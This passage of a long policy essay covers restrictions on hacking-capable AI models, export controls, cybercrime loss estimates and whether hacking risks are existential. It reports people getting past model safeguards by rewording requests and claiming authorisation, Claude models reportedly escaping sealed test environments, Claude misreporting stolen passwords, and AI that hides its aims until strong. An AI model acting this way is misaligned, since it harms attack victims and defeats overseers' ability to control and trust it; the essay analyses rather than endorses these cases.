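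Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that the model was more restrictive about coding and refused basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI had its own programme for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, which Just Security describes as a parallel to Glasswing. A tiered scheme like this lets a developer give approved security workers more access to a model's hacking ability than other users get.

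In June, on the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI said it would first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, as a preview to partners that the US government had approved. The administration had requested this, and OpenAI released the model more widely in July. Wingrove and Metz connect the request with the action against Anthropic and mention no jailbreak of GPT-5.6. Officials seem to have acted on a general worry about powerful models rather than a specific failure, though they may also have treated OpenAI more mildly than Anthropic because it was willing to cooperate before the launch.

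OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September, with filters, despite its "Critical" rating for hacking. Five months earlier, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public.

### Z.ai's warnings before the release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai could not rely on filters like OpenAI's, because it planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights. In August it voluntarily delayed their release by two weeks, citing the model's hacking ability. Z.ai wrote on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability had developed faster than it expected. It can't have been a complete surprise, because Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios.

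Before publishing the weights, Z.ai carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems. It also opened a public site for the flaws its models had found. The company claimed more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Z.ai invited open-source maintainers to have one of its models scan their code.

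These warnings probably helped some organisations, but two weeks is about how long maintainers need to fix a serious bug, and their users still have to install the patch after that. When the two weeks ended, Z.ai released the weights. It said that defenders needed an "open shield" and that the release would help them.

### China's draft export controls

Two months later, on 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published their own proposal, which would add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of export controls. It would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

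The banned list includes AI that writes malicious code and automatically alters it to avoid detection. The ban would apply if the technology met certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find vulnerabilities would need only a licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by an American law firm. Anthropic similarly blocks all help with malware but allows some searching for vulnerabilities. Defenders have to find vulnerabilities before they can fix them, but they have much less use for code that evades their own security tools.

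A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said such technologies could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if malicious groups acquired them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Yet the draft would leave foreign hackers many options, because it exempts technology that is already public, such as open-source releases, and remote use of a Chinese model through an app or website. Installing a restricted model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export.

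GLM-5.3's published weights would therefore seem to escape the controls. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the draft does not name the model.

Another item would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of very large or very capable models. It would cover models that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on one of several measures. By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold and four had passed the parameter threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Neither threshold is a good indicator of hacking ability, since GLM-5.3 is among the best open models at hacking and falls short of both.

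ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology also gives companies an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final. The final rules might not slow open releases much either, because the ministry has promised to approve licences automatically in cases involving open-source development. The ban on malicious-code technology has no such automatic approval for technology that is not yet public.

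The only part of the plan with legal force so far is a rule, in effect since 16 October, that exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies before making it. Public comments closed on 15 November. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), an article published on 3 December by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the rest as a consultation draft.

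### Weaker or closed models from Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba

Some Chinese developers limited their models while the rules were still a draft. In November 2026 the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without publishing the weights.

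Tencent and Moonshot limited their models' hacking ability rather than access to it. For open-weight models, this has an advantage over training them to refuse, because removing the refusals won't reveal a skill the model never learned. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, called removing offensive hacking material from training a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but said no method removes the risk completely. A skilled team might teach the model the missing skills, though this would take more work than removing its refusals.

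Weakening a model could also hurt defenders. Ding and Anderson write that the recent Chinese models have better defensive abilities along with weaker offensive ones. Independent tests would be needed to show how far a developer can separate the two.

The main evidence that these changes were a response to the government is that they came within weeks of the draft and amid other official signals about the risks of AI. But developers also had reason to worry about hacking itself. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. In November Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' hacking ability would reach a threshold where real harm was possible, which suggests that Tencent was at least partly concerned about hacking.

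Alibaba's motives are harder to judge. Keeping the weights private stops attackers from altering the model on their own machines. It would also let Alibaba serve customers abroad remotely without applying for an export licence. A new flagship might well pass the threshold, since at least two earlier Qwen models had more than 2 trillion parameters. Private weights also let a company charge for all use of the model, and ChinaTalk observes that openness has cost Chinese developers revenue.

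### How far hacking explains the decisions

None of these developers treated hacking ability as a reason to keep a finished model from everyone outside the company. Anthropic thought it justified limiting Mythos Preview to approved defenders, and Z.ai thought it justified a two-week delay. A short delay needs far less justification than an indefinite limit on access, so someone could consistently support what Z.ai did in August and oppose what Anthropic did in April.

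Anthropic and the US government both accepted that Mythos 5 should go only to trusted users because of its hacking ability. Their public dispute was about whether one jailbreak showed that Fable 5 gave the public the same ability. Anthropic had the stronger case on the evidence it published, but it could not rule out a worse jailbreak.

The directive's wording suggests that hacking was not the government's only concern. It excluded people by nationality, which is a sensible way to keep a strategic technology from foreign rivals but a poor way to prevent crime. On paper, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team could not. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that when the controls ended, Lutnick said the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests,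 which is also a broader concern than hacking.

Anthropic's quarrel with the administration raises the suspicion of a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. But the administration also asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which is some evidence against simple retaliation. Bove adds, citing Politico, that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. A government looking for an excuse to punish the company would have had less reason to ask first. Still, the legal order against Anthropic took its product away from everyone, whereas the request to OpenAI led to only a short delay.

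Anthropic had commercial interests of its own. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and a long fight with the government could have disrupted the sale. That may explain why it cooperated so much after insisting that the jailbreak was trivial. The developer and commentator Simon Willison said of Mythos Preview that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected that the caution was warranted in this case. Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales by withholding the model.

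The strategic motive is easier to see in China, because hacking accounts for only a small part of the draft. The same announcement covers chip designs, solar panels and gene therapies, and ChinaTalk reads the controls on leading AI models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors said in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) that Beijing was singling out industries where it has a growing edge. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

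A restriction with a self-interested motive can still be right, but the motive can affect its design. A rule meant to protect trade secrets can leave hosted models open to foreign users, because customers who send requests over the internet never see the weights. A foreign hacker could then use the model too, limited only by whatever safeguards the company had chosen to apply.

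## How much damage hacking does, and how much it could do

Whether any of these restrictions was worthwhile depends partly on how much damage hackers do. Joshua Saxe, who started the team at Meta that tests models' hacking ability, told ChinaTalk that cybercrime costs the world between $500 billion and $1 trillion a year. That is roughly 0.5% to 1% of global output. He took the lower figure from a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which gave a wide range, and the higher one from the security company McAfee.

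Both estimates are rough, since many victims never report a loss. Cybercrime also includes a lot of fraud that requires no hacking, such as talking a pensioner into sending money.

Single attacks do much less damage. John Halstead, a research fellow at GovAI, said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that what may be the costliest attack in history caused $10 billion of damage, and that very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

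### What three large attacks cost

In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom. It relied on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Estimates of the worldwide loss ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The top figure came from a risk-modelling firm rather than from losses that victims reported.

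The British health department made a narrower estimate of £92 million for the National Health Service in England, consisting of £19 million for care lost during the attack and £73 million for IT work. That total excludes any harm to patients whose appointments hospitals cancelled.

NotPetya followed a month later. Russian military hackers spread it through a Ukrainian accounting program, and it wiped data while posing as ransomware. It reached over 100 countries and did at least $10 billion of damage, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. The $10 billion figure began as a White House estimate, which a former official confirmed to *Wired*, but the government never published a full breakdown. Three of the biggest victims, the drug maker Merck, the delivery company FedEx and the shipping company Maersk, put their losses at about $1.6 billion between them,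 and the rest of the $10 billion is harder to check.

The method is clearer for Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the carmaker that shut down its systems after an attack in August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber attacks by their cost and reach, based its estimate on the length of the shutdown. JLR's main UK plants stopped for about five weeks, cutting production by nearly 5,000 cars a week, ITPro reported. The Centre modelled the lost profit and fixed costs at £108 million a week, or £540 million over five weeks. It then added the cost of rebuilding JLR's systems and the losses of suppliers, dealers and local businesses.

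The hack of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost an estimated £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and more than 5,000 British organisations lost money, according to CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn*. Hallam (2025), in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*, gives the cost as about $2.5 billion. More than half of it fell on JLR itself, and the estimate leaves out any ransom, according to National Technology News' *Jaguar Land Rover hack estimated at £1.9bn as fallout hits suppliers*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which made the estimate, had to make assumptions about the recovery because JLR had not said publicly what kind of attack it suffered.

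The Centre called this the most damaging cyber attack in British history but rated it only three on a five-point scale. Its researchers noted that the attack had not endangered lives.

### Deaths from ransomware in hospitals

Attacks on hospitals endanger lives. Staff may lose access to patients' records, scans and drug lists, and ambulances may have to take emergencies elsewhere. In *Hacked to Pieces*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks to the records of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). That is a rise from about three deaths per hundred hospitalised Medicare patients to about four, according to SecureWorld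 (2024).

McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay explain the method in an earlier draft, which covers 74 attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. To estimate an attack's effect, they measured the gap between patients in hospital on the day of the attack and patients who left during the five weeks before, then subtracted the same gap at hospitals that were not under attack. They subtracted it because people with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day and tend to be sicker, so the two groups would differ even without an attack.

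This works only if hospitals could not anticipate the attack and change which patients they admitted. The researchers found no difference in admissions, revenue or death rates in the weeks before the attack, which supports that assumption.

In the draft, the estimated effect depended on the comparison group. Compared with other hospitals in the same state, the death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 21%. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that if attacks had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Compared with hospitals attacked later, the death rate rose by 1.2 points, or 36%. The rise was larger, at 1.28 to 1.87 points, for the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care. This makes chance a less likely explanation, because if disruption causes the deaths, worse disruption should cause more of them.

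However, the draft found no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after leaving, in which case the attacks shortened lives by less than the headline figure implies. Or the 30-day data may be too noisy to show an increase of one death per hundred patients.

The number of deaths is small either way. The researchers estimated elsewhere that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in those six years. The full toll must be higher, since the study left out patients with other insurance. But only about 4% of American hospitals suffered an attack in that time.

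### Why losses have stayed bounded

Patient numbers at the affected hospital fell by 17–25% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Neighbouring hospitals prevented a worse outcome by taking in nearly all of the displaced emergency patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at those hospitals.

Electricity grids have had a similar fallback. Saxe says that experts have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s and that it has not happened. When Russian hackers cut off power to a couple of hundred thousand Ukrainians, the operators switched to manual control and restored it in four hours. He thinks physical systems often have a manual option, even when computers normally run them.

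The variety of the world's software also slows attackers. A worm spreads only among machines that share the flaw it uses, so WannaCry could not get in through that flaw on Windows computers that had the March patch. Backups let victims rebuild what they lose, though recovery has sometimes depended on luck. NotPetya destroyed nearly every copy of the directory that controlled Maersk's network. The company recovered because a power cut in Ghana had taken a server with one copy offline before the worm could reach it.

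Attackers have reasons to hold back. A ransomware gang wants its victims to stay in business long enough to pay. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, argued that the United States and China also have a strong incentive not to shut off each other's power plants and hospitals, since the victim might find out who did it. Saxe agreed about peacetime but said this restraint would not last in a war. Attacks can also do damage beyond their targets. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine, but most of its best-known damage was to companies elsewhere.

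Shared software could remove some of this protection. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone operations. The fault was accidental, and technicians could repair the machines by deleting a file. An attacker who controlled such an update could have wiped them.

Simultaneous attacks would overwhelm the spare capacity that has limited damage so far. A hacked hospital can send its patients to a nearby hospital only if that one is still working, and companies that restore hacked networks can't send the same team to every victim at once. Saxe asks what would have happened if Russia had cut the power in a hundred places while invading Ukraine, and he puts "substantial probability mass" on such attacks becoming strategically important.

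Long outages are dangerous for the same reason. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel, and fuel deliveries need working pumps and roads. A month without power could therefore do far more than thirty times the damage of a day without it, especially if the attack destroyed equipment that takes months to replace.

### Past losses and modelled catastrophes

The historical record gives little sign of anything on that scale. Tom Johansmeyer, who researches insurance and cyber conflict, counted 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, with total losses of about $310 billion after inflation, or around $12 billion a year.

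Losses in modelled scenarios are much higher. In 2015 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with Cambridge researchers on a scenario in which malware damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. They estimated the loss to the American economy at $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. In 2023 Lloyd's published another scenario, in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

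These results differ partly because they measure different things. Johansmeyer's total covers the reported costs of past attacks. The 2023 scenario estimates how far world output would fall below its expected level over five years, including lost sales at firms that weren't hacked.

The scenarios also assume that the attack succeeds, so their loss estimates are not forecasts. In the blackout scenario, the malware has to get into many control rooms unnoticed and physically damage equipment faster than crews can repair it. This may be possible, but every protection that limited past losses would have to fail at once.

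However, 25 years is too short a record to rule out rare disasters. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year would have a 78% chance of not happening in 25 years. That 1% is an illustration, not an estimate by Lloyd's. Applied to the payments scenario, it gives an average loss of $35 billion a year, about three times Johansmeyer's historical average but far less than the cost of everyday cybercrime. A 10% chance would give $350 billion a year, so the average loss depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows.

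### What AI has added to attacks so far

AI could change that probability, and it could also make ordinary attacks more common. The public cases so far are mostly of the second kind. (They are cases in which people used models to attack. Attacks that models began themselves, such as the Hugging Face break-in, raise other issues.)

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers told Claude that it was doing authorised security testing and split the work into tasks that looked harmless. They used mostly standard tools, and Claude's contribution was labour. Anthropic estimated that it did 80–90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the hackers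 had to check its results.

A case from June 2026 is better evidence that AI can supply skill. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a report by OALABS Research, which had a copy of the working files of a man who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He carelessly edited his CV on a hacked server he was using for attacks, which revealed his name and that he lived in Addis Ababa. His prompts were often vague, but the models looked up which services each company had exposed to the internet, identified possible flaws, wrote and tested exploits, and collected the data.

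The safeguards barely slowed him down. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted that he had permission. His case comes closer than any benchmark to showing that a novice can carry out real intrusions with a model's help. But it is one case, which researchers noticed because he succeeded and left his files behind, and nobody knows how many people with the same tools failed.

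The largest case is a campaign in at least 14 countries that CrowdStrike reported in October 2026. Over 11 days, a Chinese-linked espionage group that the company calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms. The group used ARTEX, a program that gives hacking tools to a language model and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek. A human operator chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at important points.

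It is unclear how many of the attacks worked. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company told another outlet about 140 were compromised, but this number includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The success rate could therefore be from about 5% to 70%.

The techniques were familiar. To get into one Greek government body, the operator gave the agent authentication keys from a 2022 copy of its mail server's directory. The organisation had apparently never changed those keys, so the agent could use them to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's email without needing a zero-day.

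Speed and breadth were new. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may have been useless, so one hacker using it did not necessarily do the work of 37. But the agents could try a target's websites, cloud accounts and email at the same time, and switch when one route failed. CrowdStrike concluded that a single operator could probably cover more targets this way than by hand, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

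Other groups are adopting the same methods. Microsoft found that another Chinese-linked group using ARTEX sometimes went from choosing a target to controlling privileged cloud accounts in under three hours, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The tool's developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate. A Google researcher told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking campaigns that run with no human involved.

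CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October by the time of its report. The company sells protection against such attacks, and its count reflects how many hackers use AI but doesn't measure the extra damage they do. A spy who used AI to break into a ministry might have got in without it, only more slowly. None of these three cases includes an estimate of losses, and stolen diplomatic email is hard to put a dollar value on. For ordinary crime, Saxe cites an FBI report that found AI added only a little damage, but he warns that gangs, like other businesses, may just be slow to adopt new tools.

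### What it would take to reach a trillion dollars a year

A simple model shows how much would have to change for losses to become much larger:

annual loss = number of successful attacks × average loss per attack

If McAfee's estimate is right, cybercrime damage has already reached $1 trillion. The calculation here starts from Saxe's lower figure of $500 billion and has two versions, which differ in which crimes AI makes more common. In the first, all cybercrime grows, including fraud. In the second, only break-ins grow, and they account for $100 billion of the starting total. That $100 billion is an invented figure, used to show how much the result depends on the share of damage from break-ins. Both versions assume that defences don't improve.

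| Number of attacks | Average loss per attack | Annual total if all cybercrime grows | Annual total if only break-ins grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| × 3 | × 0.5 | $750 billion | $550 billion |
| × 2 | unchanged | $1 trillion | $600 billion |
| × 3 | unchanged | $1.5 trillion | $700 billion |
| × 3 | × 2 | $3 trillion | $1 trillion |

The tripling comes from Saxe, who thinks coding agents have made software engineers about three times more productive and might do the same for criminals. He calls this a rough mental model. Losses would easily pass $1 trillion if all cybercrime tripled, but if only break-ins tripled, each one would also have to do twice as much damage to reach that total.

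The average loss could easily fall instead. Criminals already target many of the most profitable victims, so extra attacks may hit smaller firms with less to steal. For the average to double, attackers would probably have to cause longer shutdowns or hit suppliers that many companies share. The JLR attack was a small-scale example of the reverse case, in which many suppliers were cut off from a customer they shared.

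Disasters alone would have to be very frequent or very large to make up the difference. Adding $500 billion a year would take 50 attacks the size of NotPetya, almost one a week, or 200 the size of the JLR attack. A single event like Lloyd's payments scenario, which averages $700 billion a year ($3.5 trillion over five years), would be enough, but only while its effects lasted.

Losses could also reach $1 trillion without AI. Saxe estimates that cybercrime has grown by about 10% a year over the past decade. At that rate, annual losses of $500 billion would double in a little over seven years. If AI raised the growth rate to 20%, they would double in less than four. After four years, annual losses would be about $1.04 trillion at the faster rate and $730 billion at the slower one. AI would be responsible for only the $305 billion difference that year, and restricting one model could prevent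 only the part of that difference that attackers could not cause with another model.

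## Whether hacking harms differ in kind from existential risks

Whether hacking harms differ in kind from existential risks depends on whether hacking could cause a loss that humanity could never recover from, as an existential catastrophe would. If cybercrime cost the world a trillion dollars a year, people would be poorer, but they could keep working and rebuild what they lost.

### What makes a risk existential

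The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defines it as a risk that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He sorts harms by scope (how many people and generations they affect) and by severity. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and "crushing", his word for harms that kill people or permanently ruin their lives. An existential catastrophe is crushing and affects all, or almost all, future generations.

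Bostrom describes four classes of existential risk, of which extinction is only one. Humanity could also survive without ever reaching technological maturity, reach it in a badly and irreparably flawed form, or reach it and then ruin its prospects. Survival without maturity includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, which is the most relevant possibility for hacking because hackers are unlikely to kill everyone directly.

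Toby Ord's shorter definition, in *The Precipice* (2020), is that existential risks "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He includes extinction, a collapse with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. He explicitly excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity could emerge from them. A hacking campaign that set the world back three centuries would fall outside his definition if people then rebuilt.

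"Catastrophic risk" is a looser term, and the review *Extinction of the human species* notes that even "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) applies "catastrophic" to events that might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people without directly causing extinction, while some laws set the threshold at 50 people.

Defining existential catastrophe by its permanence can make it hard to tell whether an event is one. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a dictatorship that uses AI to take over the world. Even someone living under it could not be certain whether it would last forever or fall after a few years. People therefore have to judge how likely an event is to cause a permanent loss.

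This makes it harder to defend the claim that hacking harms differ in kind from existential risks. A permanent loss differs in kind from a temporary one, but the risk of a permanent loss is a matter of degree. To use invented figures, suppose a long blackout had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a collapse without recovery, and an attempted AI takeover had a 1 in 2 chance of succeeding permanently. The blackout would then carry the same kind of risk as the takeover attempt, but one five-hundredth as much.

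Hacking is a method, while "existential" describes a result. People can use hacking to steal a password or to black out a continent, and an AI system might use it to escape human control. It therefore makes more sense to compare particular harms than to classify hacking as a whole.

### Five possible differences

The most obvious difference is how many people suffer, which is a matter of degree. Killing everyone differs from killing nearly everyone mainly because nobody is left to recover.

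Recoverable harms also vary in how long recovery takes. A hospital may need weeks to recover from an attack, and a country might need years to rebuild its power stations. But a slow recovery differs in kind from no recovery at all, and both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential risk depend on that difference.

Hacking harms and existential risks may also differ in whether smaller cases come first and serve as warnings. Ord writes that existential risks require "foresight rather than trial and error", because they allow no second chances. Societies usually manage technology by trial and error, which Nielsen describes as allowing innovation and dealing with problems as they appear. He thinks this worked well enough for the hole in the ozone layer but could fail if capabilities jump faster than institutions can adapt. Even experts can fail to foresee such a jump, as when Admiral William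 Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman before the first nuclear test that the atomic bomb would never go off. Warnings can be frequent or rare, and more or less like the disaster they precede, so this is a difference of degree.

Defenders' ability to catch up also differs mostly in degree. Maintainers may patch a bug in two weeks, while a vaccine takes months and a new power station takes years. The difference is one of kind only if the harm destroys people's ability to respond, and in that case the difference is in whether they can recover.

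Hacking harms and existential risks differ in whether the adversary hides until it is ready. A virus spreads whenever it can, and a ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid, but an AI system with goals of its own might behave well until it was strong enough to win. This is a difference in kind because a long period without attacks is reassuring about a virus but not about such an AI system.

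It does not distinguish hackers from AI systems, though. In 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept hidden access to some organisations' networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure in a future conflict.

The table applies the five criteria to four examples. The entries for the three larger disasters are judgements about events that have not happened.

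| | Hospital ransomware | Months-long failure of several power grids | Engineered pandemic | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | patients in one area | perhaps hundreds of millions of people | potentially billions | everyone |
| Recovery | usually weeks | probably, over years | probably, unless civilisation collapses | none, if the takeover lasts |
| Small cases first | many | short, local blackouts | natural outbreaks and failed attacks | disputed |
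| Defence catches up | yes, where victims can afford it | slowly | perhaps too late | only before the takeover succeeds |
| Adversary hides | for days or weeks | yes, if a state planned it | the plotters do, but the virus does not | possibly for years |

Hospital ransomware is an ordinary harm by every criterion, and AI takeover is an existential one by nearly all of them. People who say that hacking obviously differs in kind from existential risk probably have these two cases in mind. The other two cases are harder to classify.

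A grid failure is recoverable in principle, like a ransomware attack, but a state could spend years secretly preparing to cause one. There have been small cases, such as the Ukrainian blackouts, but they did not leave every region needing help at the same time, which would be the greatest danger. According to the EA Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse must be global to count as existential. If grids failed across North America but not elsewhere, other countries could send equipment and food. The attack would then threaten humanity's future only if it had further effects, such as a nuclear war.

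A pandemic could harm as many people as an AI takeover and still leave survivors who rebuild. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superhuman AI for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola, is passed on by people without symptoms and evades vaccines. Even if it killed 99% of people, about 80 million would remain. Nielsen thinks they would be very vulnerable to war and failing infrastructure, and Greaves counts a pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns as an existential catastrophe. The virus might therefore cause a permanent loss even though it cannot plan.

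Nielsen's real example of such a cult is Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and ran chemical and biological weapons programmes. Its attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands. The attacks were a warning that some groups want an apocalypse, but people could learn little from them about what such a group could do with much better scientific help.

People dispute whether the incidents of 2026 count as small cases of AI takeover. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that several Claude models broke into three organisations from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the separate attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". These incidents show that some failures become visible early, but they offer less reassurance about a system that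 would avoid any action likely to alarm people.

### Gooen's argument about human hackers

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, argues that even widespread hacking by people with AI would not be existential. He can easily see AI-assisted attacks doing $10 billion to $100 billion of damage a year in the next few years. He doubts they would cost more than $1 trillion a year for more than five years before AI transforms the economy. He also has trouble picturing $10 trillion a year from attacks that humans control. Cybercrime may already cost nearly $1 trillion, so these figures make most sense as the damage AI adds.

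His main reason is that defenders would have the money and the motive to respond. Technology companies would lose much of their value if attackers could defeat ordinary security measures, and he puts the value at stake at $10 trillion or more. If losses approached that level, governments, companies and rich individuals would spend enormous sums on defence. He thinks people who predict disaster often overlook what this spending would buy.

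Spending more on defense could improve security a lot. Much infrastructure is insecure because it has rarely been attacked, so its owners still have easy improvements to make. Companies could move their staff to locked-down phones and computers. Gooen estimates that Apple could get an important update onto half of all iPhones in about a day. If a criminal spends $10 million using a model to search a piece of software for flaws, and the software's maker spends $100 million, the maker should find most of the flaws the criminal finds, and could do so before releasing the software.

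Gooen also expects attackers to give defenders time to react. Someone who wanted to do the most damage would stockpile attacks and launch them all at once, but Gooen doubts that most criminals are patient or coordinated enough. Countries could manage it, but they have usually avoided such destructive attacks outside wartime. Very insecure software could also work against criminals, because other hackers could steal the money they make and intelligence agencies could identify them.

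The argument about money is stronger for Apple than for a small hospital. The companies with the most to spend do not own most of the vulnerable systems, and finding a flaw does not fix it, as slow patching under Project Glasswing showed. Some protections also take years to build regardless of funding. Vapor Panda's campaign was more coordinated than the attacks Gooen expects from most criminals, although its aim was spying rather than destruction.

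These objections weaken his damage estimates more than his conclusion about existential risk. If hacking did cost $10 trillion a year, about a tenth of world output, the result would be a terrible depression, but the American economy shrank by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933 and later recovered. No damage total is enough to show that hacking is an existential threat without an explanation of why recovery would fail.

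Gooen allows two narrow exceptions. One is an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control. The other is a country such as China using cyber weapons to dominate the United States and becoming a world power without rivals. If that power ruled badly forever, the result would fit Ord's description of a permanent dystopia, even though humans had given every order.

He wants people to name these dangers separately because they call for different measures from a general effort to reduce hacking. Better backups, for example, help a hospital survive ransomware but do nothing to keep an AI system inside a developer's network. This is a good reason to separate the cases when choosing a policy, but they are not independent, since a model that is very good at hacking could help cause both dangers.

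### Whether repeated attacks could prevent recovery

Gooen expects a rise in attacks to lead to better defences. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, considers the opposite possibility, that each shock leaves society less able to withstand the next. In the usual picture, which she calls "decisive" AI existential risk, a sudden, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently reduces its prospects. In her "accumulative" alternative, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one more triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas does little but the total may permanently change the climate.

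Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has left people unable to agree on basic facts, and criminals routinely break into household devices. Mass surveillance has weakened rights and trust in government, while automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.

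The blackout does the most damage by worsening these existing problems. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The world might have recovered from the same blackout in more stable times, but the institutions that would organise the recovery no longer work.

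How often major cyberattacks happen can determine whether a society recovers or declines. As an invented example, suppose a society can rebuild up to 2% of its capacity each year, where capacity includes its power supply, hospitals and working government, and each major attack destroys 3%. It can recover fully between attacks if they happen every two years, but if they happen every year it loses a net 1% a year, and the decline speeds up if damaged institutions also rebuild more slowly. AI could contribute to such a decline by making attacks more frequent, even if none of them was unusually large.

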